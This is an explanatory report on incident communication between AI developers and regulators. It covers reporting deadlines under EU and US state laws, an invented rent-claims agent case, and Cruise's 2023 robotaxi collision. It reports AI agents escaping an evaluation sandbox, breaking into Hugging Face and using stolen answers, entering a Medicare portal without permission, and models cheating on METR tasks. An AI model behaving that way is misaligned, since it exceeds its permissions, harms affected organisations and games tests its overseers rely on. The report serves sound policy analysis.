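# How AI developers and regulators communicate during fast-moving incidents

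## What developers and regulators need to tell each other during an incident

In AI governance, incident communication is the exchange of messages between an AI system's developer and public authorities, from the first sign of trouble until the trouble ends. The main laws that touch it are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025, which covers the most capable models. The best-documented cases range from a robotaxi collision in San Francisco in October 2023 to several events in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software on their own) entered computer systems without permission. After one of these, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help the Australian government develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour, for which there was no settled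 procedure.

### An invented case

Suppose a city housing agency uses an AI agent to read claims for rent support and flag doubtful ones for a caseworker. At 02:00 on a Tuesday the developer installs an update, and the agent starts closing doubtful claims instead of flagging them, about a hundred an hour. At 09:30 the developer's automated monitor raises an alert about the number of closures in one customer's account. At 18:00 the agency will send its weekly payment file to the bank, and households with closed claims will get no rent money that week.

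By 11:00 an engineer at the developer has read enough of the logs to worry. The logs contain the software version, the time of every closure and the agent's written reasoning. The engineer can't tell from them whether the agency wanted the files closed; perhaps a manager there switched on automatic closing last week. The engineer also doesn't know that 18:00 matters. The agency's staff know why it matters and which claims belong to families in temporary housing, but they can see only a long list of closed files, which they have put down to a colleague's mistake. The national AI regulator could order the developer to withdraw the update everywhere and could warn the forty other cities that run the same agent, but nobody has told it anything.

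The agency needs a list of claim numbers before 18:00 and advice on whether to switch the agent off. It can learn the cause later. The regulator needs to know how many other customers run the same version and whether the developer can reverse the update without help. It is easy to forget that the developer needs information too. The agency has to tell it whether the closures were wrong and what harm followed, and the regulator has to tell it whether other cities have complained. The developer also needs to know when either plans to speak in public.

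Developers start an incident with more information than regulators. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much of this as undisclosed. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people seeking evidence from them, and treats post-release logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in use. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that investigators of agent incidents need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases rarely hold this information, because contributions are voluntary and an agent's reasoning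 or browsing history can be sensitive.

This information matters for the use of legal power as well as for repairs. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on orders to halt AI systems, points out that nobody can order a stop to conduct that nobody has observed. To judge whether a stop is warranted, a regulator needs access to the developer's findings and a chance to test them against contrary evidence. A regulator without the logs can still issue an order, but it would be guessing whether the order is warranted.

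The head start has limits, though. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding when to raise an international alarm. They identified a class of incident in which the developer sees the dangerous event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but not the harm. The harm happens outside the developer's systems, and no single party sees both. A developer may also have the evidence without understanding it. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which of its changes were responsible, as Ezell and colleagues recount.

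### What counts as an incident

For these reasons, a wide definition of *incident* is the useful one here: an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts in a way its developer did not authorise. Many official definitions are narrower. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm has occurred, and uses a separate word, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act also requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, however, accepts near misses, and one clause of SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed.

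A harm-based definition may be reasonable for deciding who owes a formal report, but it is a poor guide to whether the engineer should call the regulator at 11:00, when no household has yet missed a payment.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field use three terms more or less interchangeably, though they are worth distinguishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

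*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, in several directions, mostly before anything goes wrong. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This arrangement would not have helped the housing agency. So far the companies share only with one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments.

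In *incident reporting*, a company formally notifies a designated authority, within a set period, that a qualifying event has happened. Information goes only from the company to the authority.

*Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The Frontier Model Forum seems less sure which way information flows here. Its brief gives the direction as "Depends on context", while the slides it presented two days later at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST give it as "Bi-directional / multi-directional", which is closer to what the housing case requires.

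Communication during an incident falls between reporting and response, and descriptions of the two don't fully cover it. The Forum's comparison lists regulators as actors only under reporting. Under response it lists "Internal teams, affected parties", though its text adds government agencies "in serious cases", at the end of a list that starts with outside lawyers. The Forum is a body of companies, and this is how response looks from inside a company. Studies of the law have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report, none of which covers what the addressee sends back. If the regulator in the housing case replies at 11:40 to ask which other cities run the update, that is probably the most useful message of the morning, but it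 falls outside all four elements.

### The messages and the people who receive them

The *first notice* is the developer's first message telling an authority that an incident has or may have happened. An *update* is any later message that adds to or corrects it, and the *final report* is the developer's account of causes, harm and remedies, given after the incident is over. Article 73(5) of the EU AI Act already allows for this sequence by letting a company submit an incomplete initial report and supplement it later, as Latham & Watkins explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. In the Commission's template for these reports, companies at first describe only what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive root cause at the end.

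A first notice will usually consist of *partial information*, meaning facts that the sender passes on before fully checking them and marks as provisional. Sidhu and colleagues describe a simple way to label each date in a report as known, estimated or unknown, and a developer could label every other fact the same way. The engineer's notice at 11:00 could then be three lines long: the closures began at 02:00 (known), they number about 900 (estimated), and whether the agency authorised them is unknown. The agency can use this notice, and nobody can later accuse the developer of having claimed more than it knew.

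The notice also has to reach somebody, so the two sides can agree in advance on a *point of contact*, a named person or staffed desk that will receive notices at any hour. In September 2026 OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for security tips. The responsible minister later said that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

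In that case, Services Australia was the *affected agency*, a government body whose own systems or services the incident touched. A *regulator* is a public authority with legal power over the developer or over the kind of harm involved. From the same message, an affected agency wants technical detail quickly so that it can fix the vulnerability or undo the damage, while a regulator wants to know whether a legal threshold has been crossed and who else is at risk. A developer might speak freely to the agency but have its lawyers review everything it sends to the regulator.

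That separation is hard to maintain because the same ministers may answer for both the agency that runs the affected service and the laws that bind the company. The Australian government, whose portal the agent entered, also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and was preparing AI legislation at the time. Tom's Hardware reports that Services Australia is assisting the taskforce whose findings will inform that legislation. A developer in this position should assume that whatever it tells the agency's engineers will reach the people deciding whether to prosecute. This is a reason to be cautious in the first notice, though perhaps a bad one, since the same officials will eventually see how long the developer remained cautious.

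A *surprise announcement* is a public statement about an incident that one side makes before the other has had time to prepare. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before Canberra was ready, according to emails and text messages tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government can just as easily surprise the developer. If the housing agency tells reporters on Tuesday afternoon that "a cyberattack" has closed hundreds of claims, the developer will spend the evening answering questions about an attack that never happened while its engineers are still trying to restore the files.

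### Four intervals

Delay in an incident can build up in four places, and a single figure such as "84 days" doesn't show where it occurred. The Medicare dates below come from Information Age, except the date of the public statement, which is inferred from press reports.

| Interval | Housing agency (invented) | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 7½ hours | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August at the latest) |
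| Detection to first notice | 1½ hours, if the engineer calls at 11:00 | At least 29 days (to 10 September) |
| First notice to someone able to act on it | Minutes, with a staffed desk | About 36 hours until staff saw the email; nine days until the Prime Minister's office heard |
| First notice to public statement | Open to agreement | About two weeks |

The length of the first interval depends on monitoring, and automated monitoring misses many incidents. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission argues for making companies keep records beforehand because the traces leading up to an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it.

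*Awareness*, the moment at which a developer is taken to know of an incident, separates the first interval from the second, and most legal deadlines run from it. The moment can be hard to identify. In the housing case it could be the alert at 09:30, the engineer's reading of the logs at 11:00, or a lawyer's conclusion on Thursday. The AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces in *Article 73*, contains two different starting points. A company must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it "becomes aware" of the serious incident. The existence of evidence is not enough to trigger either one. OpenAI found the Medicare episode in a retrospective review of what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company had presumably held a record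 of it for weeks before anyone there knew.

The third interval depends on what "act" means, because one notice can reach the people needed for different actions at different times. The agency's security staff, who are needed to fix a server, saw OpenAI's email after a day and a half. The officials needed to warn other departments, or to ask the company hard questions at a senior level, heard about it a week later.

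The third and fourth intervals both start when the company first tells an authority, and either can end first. If the public statement comes before the people who should be acting have been told, they learn of the incident from the news. The fourth interval is negative when a company publishes before telling any authority.

### Early or checked

Most disagreement about what developers and regulators should tell each other during an incident is about whether to send information early and risk being wrong, or check it first and risk sending it too late to be used.

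OpenAI said it took weeks to give notice after the discovery because it was "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had changed position. He told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said this while apologising, so it is weak evidence about the best general policy. The Frontier Model Forum raises a serious concern on the other side, that deadlines which assume a finished analysis will yield "premature and unreliable reports". A stream of false alarms from developers would also add to the problems of a mailbox that already attracts hoaxes.

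The housing case suggests that the answer depends on what the recipient would do. Suppose the engineer calls at 11:00 and the agency holds back its payment file for a day. If the alarm is false, 40,000 households get their money on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. If the engineer instead waits until Thursday for a checked account and the alarm was real, about 1,600 households have already gone without. The agency would surely prefer the early call. If an update at 16:00 shows that the alarm was false, the agency can still send the file on time, so the early error does almost no harm.

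A public warning to forty other cities is harder to undo. Some of them will switch the agent off, local papers will report that it has been cancelling people's rent, and a correction the next day won't reach everyone who read the warning. So the regulator might reasonably want the same three-line notice at 11:00 but wait for better facts before publishing anything.

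## Legal deadlines for reporting, and how many incidents they catch

Lawmakers have set reporting deadlines, most between 24 hours and 15 days, that partly settle whether companies should report early or check the facts first. What a company must know before the reporting period begins can matter as much as the length of that period.

Six sets of rules matter most to developers of the most capable models. Two are European: Article 73 of the AI Act, and the safety chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI (models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The other four are American: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a federal securities rule for public companies.

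| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First notice due | Updates and final report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | EU AI Office; national authorities where applicable | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | Update at least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Applies to companies that signed |
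| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days (critical infrastructure or widespread infringement), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious incidents) | Company may complete an incomplete first report later | Due to start August 2026; Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional amended report | In force since 1 January 2026 |
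| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional amended report | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional amended report | Reporting duty starts 1 January 2027 |
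| US securities rule | Public companies | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after a finding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Amended filing when missing facts emerge | In force |

In all three states, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. This may not be the office listed in the table.

### The European rules

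Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

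Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know, so the housing engineer's three-line notice from 11:00 would be a respectable start. Including recommendations to authorities is a good idea that the state laws lack. The developer could use this part of the report to recommend that the authorities tell the other forty cities to switch off automatic closing.

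The four-week interval between updates is less useful. In the housing case, the agency could wait four weeks for an update, and by then the rent would have been missed and the repair probably made. The code sets only a minimum, so a company can send updates more often, but a legal department checking what the code requires will find "four weeks" in the text.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Near misses go through a slower process. The code lists them among the events that can oblige a company to revise its Model Report, the safety file it keeps with the AI Office. The company must make the revision within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the Office access to the revised file within five business days of approving it.

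The reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run a water supply or decide who gets public benefits. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from the one in Article 55, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines address only Article 73. A company that sells a high-risk system built on its own model may therefore have to send two reports to different offices.

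Awareness is harder to date under Article 73 because the article has two starting points for the deadline. *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, an unsigned compliance guide, starts the clock only once the company has found a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident. On a stricter reading, the 15 days run from when the company becomes aware of the incident itself.

It is less clear whether Article 73 binds anyone in December 2026 than whether the other rules do. Under the original Act, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases into 2028. A duty to report on high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that define them apply. A company should confirm the current date before assuming that Article 73 does or does not apply.

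### The American rules

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and require them to report any "critical safety incident". The reporting form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but none of the three laws requires an amendment or a final report.

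The state laws differ in how long companies have to report an incident and when that period starts. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but leaves open whether a strong suspicion is a discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, either from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has. The second starting point prevents a company from delaying the deadline by asking its lawyers to hold off on a determination. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the reasonable-belief test.

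Only California's law is in force. The New York State Senate lists the RAISE Act as taking effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it, including incident reporting, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). SB 315's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits follow in 2028.

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register a first, second and third point of contact, who must answer inquiries from officials. This helps the state know whom to call at the company, which is the easier half of the problem. Developers get "a mechanism" for filing reports, which might be a web form, and neither law requires anyone to monitor it around the clock.

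US federal law imposed no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour in mid-September 2026, according to an explainer by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster. A bill before Congress would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before a new Congress sits in January 2027.

The securities rule is older and has a different purpose, which is to inform investors. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and can't unreasonably delay that decision. The only national-security exception requires the US Attorney General to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and the first delay lasts at most 30 days. Because the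 filing is public, a company that complies with the rule before briefing its safety regulator takes the regulator by surprise.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly cover content. Providers that discover illegal content must remove it, adjust their models and report to the relevant departments (Convergence Analysis, 2024). A Chinese draft from December 2023, which covers cybersecurity incidents in general, proposed a one-hour deadline for reporting the more serious ones.

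### One incident on every clock

Suppose that in March 2027 a publicly traded American developer sells an agent that runs pumps for a water company in an EU country. Assume that Article 73 applies by then, that the agent counts as a high-risk system, and that its unauthorised use of the pump controls counts as a cybersecurity breach. On Monday 1 March the agent bypasses a limit on which controls it may use and shuts down two pumps. A pipe bursts and injures a repair worker. The water supply is back by evening.

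On Tuesday the water company complains, and the developer's support desk opens a ticket. On Wednesday at 16:00 an engineer reads the logs, concludes that the agent probably caused the burst, and switches the agent off everywhere. An internal review confirms the cause on Monday 8 March. On Friday 12 March the executives decide that lost contracts have made the incident material to investors.

| Who hears | When the clock starts | Last lawful moment for the first notice |
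|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Wednesday 3 March, 16:00 (reasonable belief) | Saturday 6 March, 16:00 |
| EU AI Office | Wednesday 3 March (awareness of the model's involvement) | Monday 8 March |
| National market surveillance authority | Tuesday 2 March if the complaint counts as awareness, otherwise Wednesday 3 March | Wednesday 17 or Thursday 18 March |
| California | Wednesday 3 March, or Monday 8 March if discovery requires confirmation | Thursday 18 or Tuesday 23 March |
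| Investors | Friday 12 March (finding of materiality) | Thursday 18 March |

If the developer uses all the time it has, officials in New York and Illinois will learn of a burst pipe in Europe at least eleven days before the market surveillance authority of the country where it burst. This order is an accident of how the laws were drafted. In December 2026, when neither state's law is in force, the AI Office would learn first. A conscientious developer would report to the market surveillance authority sooner, because Article 73 also requires it to report immediately once it sees a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, which here means Wednesday evening.

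Small changes in the facts would change the deadlines in the table. If the damage to the water supply were serious and irreversible, the European limit would fall to two days, and the developer would have to report to the AI Office by Friday 5 March. If the agent were still running other cities' pumps on Wednesday and somebody might die, the American 24-hour rule would apply. The developer would then have until Thursday afternoon to work out which authority is "appropriate" and report to it, so it would be better to settle that question before an incident. The state laws apply only if getting past a limit counts as a "loss of control", a term that none of them defines.

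None of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the affected party, in this case the water company, anything. All 50 US states have laws on notifying people about data breaches, but those laws cover certain kinds of personal information, not pump settings.

These rules would help the housing agency from the earlier example less. The agent there didn't injure or deceive anyone or break into anything, so the state laws and the securities rule would never apply. In Europe, wrongly closing benefit claims might infringe fundamental rights. The developer would then have 15 days to report the incident, but the payment file was due to go out seven hours after the engineer began to worry.

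### Whether the state laws cover the Hugging Face breach

The best test of the state definition so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty under that definition to report the incident.

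The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The breach hurt nobody physically and cost far less than $1 billion, so none of these three categories covers it.

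The remaining category does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena see arguments both for and against calling the agents' behavior deceptive. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

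The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

They think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage, but so could an agent with most other improvements in capability, and a breach with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. This element may be closer to satisfied than they suggest, because the statutes' definition of catastrophic risk lists two kinds of conduct that closely resemble the breach: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. The breach lacked only the scale. A state attorney general could argue that it showed how large-scale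 harm would happen, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue the opposite in good faith. That room for disagreement is itself a problem for a law with a 72-hour deadline.

The European code fits the breach better. Its five-day category names cyberattacks, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, which suggests that testing before release counts. But the code uses the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a lawyer could still argue that the breach did not have to be reported. Another OpenAI episode falls more clearly outside the code. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was neither a security breach nor a measurable harm.

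Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the state laws put investigation before reporting. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident signals greater danger, without extensive investigation. A report is meant to start that investigation, so the law shouldn't make the report wait for the results. The reporting form makes this worse because one of its few items is the reasons the incident qualifies, so a developer has to finish the legal analysis before it can fill in the form.

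They would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Where a full report would get in the way of containing an incident, they would accept a simple notice, with the details to follow once the incident is over or when officials ask.

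This seems right, but they argue mainly for broader reporting and much less for faster reporting. They think many events like the Hugging Face breach could be reported on a more relaxed timetable, with rapid reporting reserved for a small number of the most severe. That would suit a regulator trying to learn lessons, but not Hugging Face, which had an unknown intruder in its systems and would have wanted to know quickly whose it was.

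### The case against broad triggers

AI models constantly do unexpected things, and a duty to report anything unexpected would cover all of them. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every such attempt, a state emergency office would receive more reports than it could handle, and the one that mattered would be hard to find among them.

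Broad reporting duties may also discourage voluntary sharing. An engineer can now ring a contact at a government institute and describe strange behaviour from last night's test. If that behaviour triggers a 72-hour reporting deadline, and a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for missing it, the company will want its lawyers on the call, and some of those calls won't happen. Convergence Analysis notes that observers credit the success of the US system for reporting aviation near misses to its being voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A company might also look less hard for problems, because it can't miss a deadline for reporting one it never found. Arnold and Llerena recognise a similar incentive when a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum requirements for that assessment. The company then has reason to do a poor assessment or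 none.

The voluntary system also creates a perverse incentive. Arnold and Llerena observe, in discussing the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Severe incidents will probably continue whatever the rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will inevitably have severe incidents over time, and adds that audits before release may not prevent all of them. This makes small early events more valuable to a regulator, but a harm threshold excludes them.

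The worry about voluntary sharing is plausible, but for AI it rests mostly on analogy. It also seems to apply more to burdensome duties than to broad ones. A broad duty to send three lines, with no penalty for an honest mistake, would take an engineer perhaps ten minutes. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that light requirements can cover many kinds of event, while burdensome ones suit narrow categories. Existing laws already offer some reassurance. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

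### Counting what the rules catch

Nobody outside government can yet say how many incidents the new laws have caught. California accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 requires the state to publish annual summaries starting in January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states will anonymise and aggregate their summaries, so readers may learn how many reports a state received, but not when a particular report arrived or what it left out.

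Public databases are larger, but they cover only incidents that somebody has already made public, so they can't show how many companies kept to themselves. The AI Incident Database had compiled reports on 1,140 incidents, and the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Both also include deepfake scams alongside system failures, and many of the scams wouldn't require a developer to notify anyone.

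Some evidence suggests that incidents are underreported. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found insufficient reporting by AI developers and users. Securities filings are unlikely to capture the missing incidents, because the four-day rule covers only material cybersecurity incidents, and a chatbot can give many people bad advice without affecting a large company's share price.

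Even a perfect count would leave out most of what matters in a fast-moving incident. It would include OpenAI's email to the Australian security mailbox as one notice sent, but it wouldn't show that nobody read the email for a day and a half, or whether the people who did read it could get an answer to a question. The reporting laws have the same gap, since a developer and a regulator could comply with all of them without ever speaking to each other. The state laws require officials to review reports but not to acknowledge them. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures but doesn't require it to tell the company about other complaints.

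As of November 2025, companies' own commitments mostly hadn't filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for companies' frameworks for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. OpenAI told the Institute that it had escalation thresholds and staff on call, and listed only internal teams among those it coordinates during an incident.

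Two of the five had promised to tell governments about certain models. Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on a model's capabilities, so an incident involving a less capable model wouldn't trigger either.

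The most relevant answer came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which reported having a named incident commander, a 24/7 duty roster, and a 24-hour communication protocol with points of contact at the relevant government agencies. It also said it had run at least one live emergency drill in the past year. These are the company's own answers to a questionnaire, and nobody has published a record of the arrangement working in a real incident.

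## The Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023

An earlier case of a company communicating badly with its regulators is unusually well documented. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told officials about the collision within hours but did not mention the dragging. In January 2024 it filed a 105-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 internal documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors. Regulators gave their own account in orders and sworn statements.

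GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed what was left into its own work on driver assistance. The federal crash-reporting rule that applied to Cruise is still in force. Its current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, took effect in June 2025. This version no longer requires reports of some tow-away crashes of cars with driver assistance, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. In 2026 NHTSA asked to continue the programme for three more years, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review*.

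### The first night

At 21:29 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, then fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane, which also hit her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her in the Cruise car's place. The car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. After pausing for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off again with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. Exponent thought an attentive human would have stayed stopped.

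Cruise could therefore reasonably say that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident, but its own car had then dragged the woman. For the first few hours, Cruise's leaders did not know about the dragging. Within minutes they had a 14-second video, which showed the Nissan's part but ended before the dragging began. The fire department's statement mentioned only a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, and early press reports blamed Cruise. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege", and more than 200 employees passed through an online war room where staff concentrated on correcting the story.

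Cruise first notified regulators a little over three hours after the collision, well within the 24 hours that the new state AI laws allow for reporting the most urgent dangers. At 00:45 it left a voicemail with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits. A minute later an employee texted an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The text said that there had been an incident and acknowledged that Cruise was still gathering the facts.

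Cruise already had evidence of the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 02:14, but the system didn't alert anyone until 06:28. By 02:23 the company's database also had a contractor's photographs from the scene, some of which showed how far the car had travelled. Remote operators in Arizona may have seen or heard the second movement as it happened, but Cruise didn't interview them until the following week.

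At 03:45 Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in a channel with 77 colleagues that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. When someone asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, he replied that he believed so. If a single moment has to mark when Cruise became aware of the dragging, this exchange is a good candidate. More than 100 people attended meetings at 06:00 and 06:45 where staff discussed the dragging.

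### What the press heard

Overnight, Cruise's communications team drafted a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, before anyone on the team knew it was false. At 06:45 senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. One person recalled that they feared Cruise would lose credibility by editing what it had already said.

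CNBC and ABC News published versions of the false statement that morning, and staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. They also showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging. The head of communications thought Cruise owed regulators the full facts but owed the press nothing. On 6 October, Forbes reported the dragging, with a San Francisco politician as its source. Cruise removed the false statement from its notes a week later.

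### What officials were shown

At 09:05 a Cruise team met to prepare for a meeting with NHTSA. According to the notes, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. If NHTSA asked about the second movement, the team would answer that Cruise was looking into it and had only a preliminary analysis. That answer would have been a good update with partial information if Cruise had given it at the start of the NHTSA meeting.

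This made the disclosure depend on Wood's home internet connection. The table follows Quinn Emanuel's account of 3 October.

| Authority | Time | What happened with the video | Whether the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | About 10:05 | Cruise played it twice over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA | 10:30 | It kept freezing; Wood also paused it after the impact and didn't resume | No |
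| DMV and Highway Patrol | 11:30 | The two sides dispute which video Cruise played and how much of it | No |
| CPUC | About 12:30, by phone | Cruise says it offered the video; the analyst swore it did not | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | 15:30 | It played cleanly, perhaps six times | Yes: officials asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

The 15:30 meeting is the closest thing to a control in this case. Wood played the same video, and Cruise again volunteered nothing about the dragging, but this time the officials could see the car move and asked about it. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed the movement. The video could therefore inform people if it played properly and they watched to the end, but several Cruise staff recalled that some DMV officials had looked away in shock. Cruise could have avoided problems with both playback and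 viewers looking away by describing the dragging aloud in a single sentence.

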